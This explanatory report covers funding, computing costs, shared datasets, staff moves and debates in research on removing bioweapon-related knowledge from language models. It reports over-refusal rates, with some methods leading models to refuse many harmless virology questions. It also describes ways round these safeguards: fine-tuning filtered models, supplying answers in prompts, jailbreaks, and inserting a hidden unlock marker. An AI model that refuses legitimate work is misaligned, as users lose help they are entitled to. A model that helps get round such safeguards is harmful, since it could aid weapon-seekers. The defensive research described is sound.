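In October 2026 the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The same package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens (Collins, 2026, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*). Both are defences against pathogens themselves, whereas removal research tries to stop models from helping people make them.

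### Donated computing and other help in kind

O'Brien and colleagues developed the filters on GPUs donated by CoreWeave and pretrained the models on a cluster of 128 Nvidia H100 GPUs under the $476,000 contract. They ran the tampering experiments on Isambard and thanked the GW4 group of British universities and the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, for maintaining it.

The paper does not name the supplier or the payer for that contract. It thanks Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing, for help with hardware faults during pretraining, so Prime Intellect may have supplied the cluster. The money could have come from EleutherAI's donations, UK AISI's budget or an unnamed donor. Readers have good reason to want to know who paid, because this is the study's largest disclosed cost and EleutherAI had an interest in the outcome.

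Gifts in kind are hard to value. A cloud company that lends idle GPUs gives up much less than their rental price, and it may win customers among the researchers who use them. In the largest recent offer, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million of model credits to the British government's biosecurity initiative, as Collins reports. That exceeds the £165 million promised for the laboratory and the countermeasures together, but running the models will presumably cost the companies less than the credits' face value.

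Credits cover the use of a finished model, which could sort documents for a filter or write test questions, as Claude did for *Deep Ignorance*. The expensive part of a filtering study is training a new model on the filtered data, which credits don't cover.

AI companies also give money jointly. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. A shared fund makes a researcher less dependent on any one company. Neither the WMDP paper nor *Deep Ignorance* lists the fund among its supporters.

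### What it costs to train one filtered model

A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a language model at six operations per parameter for every token of text. For a model the size of EleutherAI's, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, this gives

$$C \approx 6PD = 6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

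O'Brien and colleagues measured an average speed of 558 trillion operations a second on each GPU. At that speed, the training would take

$$\frac{2.3 \times 10^{22}}{(5.58 \times 10^{14}) \times 3600} \approx 11{,}400 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

The real figure was 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on 128 GPUs. The difference arose mainly because the team saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when needed.

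The table converts hours to dollars by assuming a price of $4 an hour for an H100, the rate Maiwald and colleagues used for their protein models. At $2 an hour, every cost except the contract would halve.

| Training | GPU-hours | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One model, by the rule of thumb | 11,400 | $46,000 |
| One model, as measured | 15,600 | $63,000 |
| One filtered and one unfiltered model | 31,300 | $125,000 |
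| All the pretraining behind EleutherAI's released models | 68,200 | $273,000 |
| What the $476,000 contract would buy | 119,000 | $476,000 |
| The larger gpt-oss model (OpenAI) | 2,100,000 | $8,400,000 |

The figure in the fourth row is lower than it would be for 18 separate training runs because the released models share much of their training. Together they needed four first phases of 500 billion tokens each and eight final phases of 50 billion each, a total of 2.4 trillion tokens. At $4 an hour, this training would leave about $200,000 of the contract for trial runs, failures and idle time. The team may also have paid a higher rate, which would be about $7 an hour if the contract covered only the released models.

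WMDP therefore cost about three times as much as one 6.9-billion-parameter model. Hundreds of researchers can reuse its questions without anyone paying for them again, but anyone who wants to test a new filter has to train at least one new model.

Filtering took less than 1% as many operations as training a model, but it occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, nearly a fifth of what a training run uses, and would cost about $11,500 to rent. Many of the GPUs were probably idle for part of that time because the keyword search ran on the machines' CPUs. The cost is still small, and a developer can use the filtered data for more than one model.

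Ordinary research grants can pay for filtering studies at this size. The largest Challenge Fund award, about $268,000, would cover a filtered and an unfiltered model and leave more than half for salaries. Carnegie Mellon's unlearning grant is larger than the entire EleutherAI contract. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the shortage of such studies outside companies to both cost and effort. Effort may now be the bigger obstacle, since few academic groups have pretraining experience.

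Training costs rise steeply with model size. Training two models as large as the bigger gpt-oss would cost almost $17 million, over 40% of what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on its 2025 funding call. Philanthropists could perhaps afford that once, but not for every new filter, so tests at that scale will depend on AI companies or on governments with their own supercomputers.

### The criticism that a few funders share the same views

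Two publications in 2023 accused Open Philanthropy of having too much influence over the debate on AI and bioweapons. In the essay *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn examined the biological evidence behind a policy paper on restricting powerful open models, and concluded that the citations gave very little support and that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all of the weak studies. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also paying, through a fellowship organization, for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. If both were right, Open Philanthropy was funding the research, the policy proposals based on it and some of the people advising politicians on those proposals.

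The essay traced much of that evidence to a classroom experiment that Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT published in June 2023. It dealt more briefly with a newer experiment by Anjali Gopal, Esvelt and others, which came out after the policy paper and tested whether open models would help people obtain pandemic viruses. The newer experiment had no comparison group working without a language model, so it couldn't show how much the model helped. It is also directly relevant to removal research, because Gopal, Esvelt and two of their co-authors later helped write WMDP, which cites the experiment as evidence that language models may help people procure pathogens.

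Grant records support part of the criticism. Open Philanthropy funded the center that convened the WMDP consortium and the nonprofit that supplied much of its biology material. Open Philanthropy reports that it also gave $264,000 to Esvelt's research group at MIT. These organizations decided what counted as hazardous knowledge, and most later studies of unlearning and filtering used their definition.

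Funders choose people who already share their concerns, so a grant to a worried biologist doesn't show that the money caused the worry. Grantees have also published findings that were inconvenient for their funders. In January 2024, RAND, a research institute that Open Philanthropy had also supported, published an experiment in which teams that used a language model to plan a biological attack did not produce significantly better plans than teams with only the internet. The experiment used 2023 models, and newer ones do far better on virology tests, so the result is weak evidence about the risk today.

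In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy told applicants that existing unlearning methods had failed, and it required a test that those methods could not pass. This is also evidence that it was not paying for favorable results about unlearning.

These replies defend the researchers' honesty more convincingly than their choice of questions. Researchers have often tested whether a model still has the removed knowledge, but rarely whether removing it would hinder someone trying to make a weapon, which is the assumption the critics doubted. Such a study would need human participants and careful security, and a funder who already accepts the assumption has less reason to pay for it.

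A laboratory can now combine grants from several funders, as Liu's has, and the British government has become a large source of money with its own priorities. Public records don't allow a more exact measure of how concentrated the funding is. Open Philanthropy publishes the size of most of its grants, but the announcement of the Schmidt Sciences award gives no figure, and nobody has said who paid for EleutherAI's training runs or WMDP's questions. Any tally will therefore tend to exaggerate the share of the funder that discloses the most.

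## Shared data, shared staff and disputes over the approach

The organizations in this field share a small pool of data and specialists. Many studies use WMDP both to define hazardous knowledge and to test for it, and some of the people who wrote WMDP later worked on data filtering elsewhere. Researchers still disagree openly about whether removing knowledge is the right approach, and one of the sharper critics of *Deep Ignorance* is its first author.

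### The same papers from start to finish

O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP biology papers at almost every stage of *Deep Ignorance*:

1. A language model extracted the filter's keywords from the papers.
2. The team trained the classifier on 67,517 examples of proxy knowledge, of which about 90% were WMDP papers or rewritten versions of them. More than half of the harmless examples also came from WMDP's makers. They even included the cybersecurity forget set, since a text on hacking is harmless as far as biology is concerned.
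3. In the main attack, the team fine-tuned the models on the papers.
4. Claude wrote the questions for the test with information in the prompt from the papers' abstracts.
5. The WMDP exam, with questions drawn partly from the same papers, supplied the main biology scores.

Shared data makes studies much easier to compare. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still used WMDP papers as the forget set, Wikipedia text as the retain set and WMDP questions as the score, so its new method could be compared directly with RMU.

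The drawback is that the filter and the exam miss the same subjects. If the training data covers a dangerous subject that WMDP leaves out, the keywords would probably not catch it, the classifier would have been trained on no examples of it, and the exam would have no questions on it. A model could learn the subject thoroughly and still score no better than chance.

WMDP leaves out some hazardous topics. Li and colleagues focused on viruses that could cause a pandemic and included only some material on weapons that don't spread between people, such as anthrax. They also omitted areas of dual-use biology that they considered too sensitive to list in a public benchmark. WMDP doesn't cover nuclear or radiological weapons.

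Reuse also affects what is known about the filter's mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues report that the keyword search found 98.0% of the proxy documents in a test set made up of WMDP papers and rewrites. When they added ordinary web pages, the figure was 98.2%. That looks like evidence that the search works on the open web, but the added pages were all ones that the search had already flagged. It couldn't miss any of them. The second figure follows from the first:

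$$\frac{0.980 \times 9{,}782 + 1{,}027}{10{,}809} \approx 98.2\%$$

Proxy knowledge appeared in 9,782 WMDP papers and rewrites and in 1,027 added web pages. The test shows that the search identifies WMDP papers, even when they are rewritten as lectures or exams, but it can't show how many hazardous web pages the search missed.

The attacks reused papers that closely matched the exam, which put the filter at a disadvantage. Because of the reuse, the study may overstate how completely the filter removed hazardous knowledge and understate how long its effect on the exam would last.

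Chen and colleagues at Anthropic relied less on WMDP. They used its questions to generate test documents for their classifiers and to score the finished models, but the classifier they chose was trained on examples labelled under a separate policy on weapons information. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) used WMDP for training and testing, although they reject both filtering and unlearning.

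Several later studies chose other targets:

| Study | What the team tried to remove or control | How it measured the result |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Knowledge in WMDP papers | WMDP questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons information, as defined in Anthropic's policy | WMDP questions |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology in Wikipedia | Prediction of unseen text |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Prediction of medical text; medical exams |
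| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp | Prediction of text in each subject |
| Lee and colleagues | Knowledge in WMDP papers | WMDP questions |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Prediction of amino acids, mutations and folding |
| *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* | Knowledge in WMDP papers and documents | WMDP questions |

Filtering also reduced the targeted knowledge and mostly spared the rest in studies of medicine and viral proteins, so the basic result isn't specific to WMDP. But most of these other targets are further from weapons than WMDP is. Filtering out medical knowledge provides little evidence about whether a filter would catch a hazard that WMDP omits.

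### Four people who moved

Anjali Gopal helped define the biosecurity risks of AI before she worked on removing hazardous knowledge from models. In February 2024, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan sent SecureBio's recommendations on AI and biosecurity to NIST, the US standards agency, asking for rigorous testing of models before release. Gopal signed as a research scientist at MIT, and a month later the WMDP paper listed her under both MIT and SecureBio. By August 2025 she was at Anthropic and one of 11 co-authors on its filtering study.

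She brought detailed knowledge of what WMDP's biology questions cover and leave out, which few machine-learning researchers have. The move also added to Anthropic's links with SecureBio. Anthropic uses SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test to track Claude's knowledge of virology, and reported that within a year Claude went from below the level of world-class experts to comfortably above it. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, all the frontier companies have cited its tests in documents about major releases. An outsider who wanted to check Anthropic's biology results without relying on SecureBio would have to find other virologists and write new tests.

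Lennart Justen, another WMDP author, with MIT and SecureBio affiliations, stayed outside the companies. The MIT Media Lab lists him as a master's student in Sculpting Evolution, Kevin Esvelt's research group. Esvelt supervised his thesis, *Advancing Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, in which Justen (2025) warned that current defences often fail to detect new pathogens. By October 2026 he was at the Broad Institute and had co-authored the UK AISI study of protein models, which needed people who could sort viruses by the danger they pose.

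Fabien Roger worked on testing unlearning at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and then joined Anthropic. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic later cited his paper with Aghyad Deeb as a reason to filter data instead of trying to make a model unlearn it afterwards.

Kyle O'Brien, who had experience with pretraining, went from EleutherAI to Geodesic Research, a new nonprofit in Cambridge, England. According to *Announcing Geodesic Research*, he met the team through the ERA fellowship, and seed money from JueYan Zhang and the AGI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund allowed Geodesic to hire him. In its funding application on Manifund, Geodesic lists O'Brien's strong relationships with UK AISI as an asset.

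Little evidence suggests that these moves have made anyone lenient. Justen's new team showed that fine-tuning could cheaply undo a filter, and O'Brien has publicly criticized his own paper. Gopal's case is harder to judge because Anthropic decides what its staff publish about its models.

A more likely drawback is that people carry the same view of the hazard from one project to the next. WMDP's biology section concentrates on pandemic viruses, and every filter in the protein study removes viral proteins. Some bacteria and plants make deadly poisonous proteins, which stayed in the training data unless they resembled a viral protein. There is good reason to put pandemics first, since a poison can't spread from person to person, but the protein study could not have shown whether that priority is wrong.

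Lee and two colleagues work at NAVER AI Lab, part of a South Korean internet company. None of them worked on WMDP or the main filtering studies, but they took their training papers and test questions from WMDP. The protein study shared people with WMDP but used different data. It is probably the better check for gaps in WMDP, because reusing the same questions can't reveal what they leave out, even when the researchers are new.

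### Anthropic's doubts and O'Brien's reply

Early in 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research started an online discussion of whether filtering was worth doing. He passed on doubts from Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic and had explained why the company decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons.

Wei agreed with the main argument for filtering, that a model without hazardous knowledge is little use to someone who jailbreaks or steals it. But Anthropic had found that removing only text directly about such weapons made a fairly small difference. Removing more gave mixed results, and Wei expected an effective filter to remove so much biology and chemistry that scientists would lose a useful tool. He also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research online. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen users' questions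 and the model's answers, because it can update them when a new jailbreak appears.

O'Brien, speaking for himself, replied that this was useful to know but left out most of what a reader would need to judge it. He asked how much neighbouring knowledge the filtered models had lost, whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or something more careful, and whether it had replaced what it removed with harmless biology. He thought the replacement mattered a good deal. In *Deep Ignorance*, the weak filter replaced some of the discarded documents with others that the keyword search had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science in the data about the same. He also asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

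Wei gave no figures for his first claim, so the best test is published results. In Anthropic's own study, filtering cut the model's margin above random guessing by a third. *Deep Ignorance* found that the lightest filter cut that margin by about 40% and the strongest by about two thirds, averaged over the two repaired versions of the exam. Narrow filtering therefore has some effect, but it leaves more than half of the measured knowledge in place. Calling that effect "fairly small" is defensible for a company whose models start with far more knowledge than the ones tested.

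His second claim is harder to test. O'Brien correctly pointed out that his filtered models had kept their school and college biology, but even the unfiltered model scored only 45% on a general knowledge exam, so it had little expert biology to lose. A professional who uses a frontier model for research might notice damage that wouldn't show up on a college-level exam, and no public experiment has trained a model good enough to find out.

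Another participant said that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons-related data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the risk level that triggers stricter safeguards, but that the model had not ended up clearly below it. If so, Wei's view rests partly on experience with a real product. But without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or the task was impossible.

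O'Brien also proposed a way around the trade-off. A company could train a model on filtered data for nearly everyone to use, then train a copy further on the removed material for registered biologists. Li and colleagues had suggested much the same for unlearning in 2024. Rathi and Radford suggest it for token filtering, arguing that a developer could add the missing knowledge back fairly efficiently, while an attacker would find it expensive.

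The gap between the amounts of training that a developer and an attacker need is smaller than it sounds. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 0.1% as much text as pretraining, and a developer's extra training could be similarly short. The developer's advantage is a sorted collection of the removed documents, which the attacker lacks. The plan therefore makes good sense for a company that keeps both versions on its own servers, but it does nothing for open-weight models. O'Brien's strongest point was that these models need filtering most, because they have no classifiers or monitoring as a backup.

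### The missing study of scale

Both men would have learned a lot from a study of how filtering works as models grow. O'Brien said EleutherAI and Geodesic had wanted to run one but lacked the computing power, and that they might do so in the second half of 2026.

A rough calculation shows why. Developers often train on about 20 tokens per parameter to make good use of their computing budget. A model with 70 billion parameters would then need

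$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

At $4 per GPU-hour and the speed EleutherAI's GPUs reached, training that model would cost almost $1.2 million. Training both a filtered and an unfiltered version would cost about $2.3 million, nearly five times the computing contract for *Deep Ignorance*. A study of scale also needs several smaller pairs.

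Two studies with ties to Anthropic, one by Rathi and Radford and the other by Roland and colleagues, found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, up to five billion parameters. This is weak evidence against the idea, raised in the same discussion, that a larger model will work out what the filter removed. It is weak because both teams relied mainly on how well models predict text, while working out a missing laboratory step takes reasoning, which models of that size aren't good at.

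Geodesic's accounts of what holds it back differ. In its Manifund application, it says the bottleneck is staffing, not computing. Tice, one of its two founders, writes that the group now has the computing for experiments that need a lot of data. These statements may simply come from different months. But more computing for Geodesic won't necessarily produce the filtering study that O'Brien wanted. Geodesic describes its main question as how to give models a good starting point for alignment, meaning for behaving as their developers intend, and O'Brien describes it as a lab for compute-intensive safety research in general.

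### O'Brien's second thoughts

By the autumn of 2026, O'Brien was warning that companies might be treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models, and that *Deep Ignorance* had been too optimistic. He thought the paper should have stressed that filtering stops a model from learning something during pretraining but can't stop an attacker from teaching the model that information later or putting it in the prompt.

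One footnote especially bothered O'Brien. In it, the team argued that a model with a search tool would add little to what an attacker could find alone. He now considers that a failure of foresight, based on the chatbots of the time. He said he can write code himself and still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an agent that finds, reads and applies the right papers could help an attacker far more than the papers alone.

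The technical half of the warning is well supported. His team had found that no combination of defences survived fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the answer, and the protein study found that fine-tuning took few resources. His example about agents is weaker evidence because it concerns programming, where an agent can test its work immediately. It couldn't do the same in virology because it can't grow a virus.

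The claim about companies has less evidence behind it. When another participant asked which companies he meant, the only real candidate to come up was Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, which had publicized its efforts to limit a new model's hacking ability. O'Brien thought the company's own test results looked weak and that the headlines didn't reflect this. Other developers have mostly given the opposite impression. OpenAI calls filtering one layer among several, and Reflection AI released a very large open model without filtering for weapons knowledge. O'Brien also complained that open-weight developers had barely begun to invest in filtering. Both complaints can be true, since a company can heavily publicize light filtering, but one example doesn't show that this is common.

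His view of what the field needs also changed within the year. In the first discussion, he wanted computing power to study a known method at larger scale. In the second, he said that the obstacle was scientific, and that developers should look for ways to stop open models from learning dangerous material later or reasoning about it when it is supplied in a prompt. For funders, this would shift the priority from renting GPUs to supporting people with new ideas.

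### Teaching the model what to refuse

Lee and colleagues disagree with removing hazardous knowledge. They argue that a model without it can't tell a dangerous question from a similar harmless one, so it either refuses too many questions or answers both kinds badly. Their method, token inoculation, keeps the knowledge and ties it to a special marker.

They start with a finished model and train it further on the WMDP biology papers. A program scores each sentence on how much more it reads like text about manipulating viruses than like clinical text, and places the marker before those above a threshold, about 40% of the collection. The team then fine-tunes the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. Users never get the marker, so the model should refuse their hazardous questions.

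On a model with 14 billion parameters, the score on WMDP biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the average on general knowledge, biology and virology fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. With RMU, the two scores were 22.9% and 72.7%. Ordinary refusal training cut the WMDP score to 1.9% but lowered the average to 47.9%, because the model refused many harmless questions.

Lee and colleagues rank the methods by a combined score:

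$$S = 1 - \frac{W_{\text{after}}}{W_{\text{before}}} \qquad U = \frac{V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}} \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

W is accuracy on WMDP and V is accuracy on ordinary virology. Token inoculation scored 0.83 and RMU 0.69. But under this formula, a model can score higher by refusing to answer than by not knowing the answer. A model that had lost every hazardous fact and nothing else would still get 25% of the WMDP questions right by guessing. Its S would be 0.68 and its U would be 1, for a total of 0.81, which is lower than token inoculation's score.

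The team's test without answer options avoids this problem, and token inoculation still came first, scoring 0.87 to RMU's 0.76. The model trained with token inoculation refused 88% of the hazardous questions, but also 30% of the ordinary virology questions, which is a lot for a method meant to be selective. Refusal training alone led to refusals on 48% of the ordinary questions. RMU hardly refused anything and mostly gave wrong answers. Language model judges found usable hazardous detail in 14% of RMU's answers and 7% of token inoculation's. Some of the detail in RMU's answers must have been wrong, and a wrong procedure could hinder an attacker as easily as help one.

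To test whether knowledge makes refusal more precise, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. This is decent support for the idea within their method, but it doesn't show that a model without the knowledge must refuse badly, and they did not compare their method with pretraining filtering. In Rathi and Radford's refusal tests, the token-filtered model did better than the unfiltered one, and the document-filtered model did badly. The filtering method seems to matter at least as much as whether the model has seen the material.

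A year earlier, Chen and colleagues had raised the main objection to this family of methods, that a model trained this way still learns the harmful material, so a jailbreak might bring it out. Lee and colleagues tested the most obvious trick, typing the marker into the question, and the model refused slightly more often than before. Someone who got past the refusal another way would find the knowledge intact. Anyone with the model's parameters could also insert the marker directly, so the method doesn't help developers of open-weight models, and Lee and colleagues recommend it only for companies that keep their models on their own servers. Those companies can already screen questions and answers with classifiers, as Anthropic does, so the method would mainly help them refuse fewer harmless questions.
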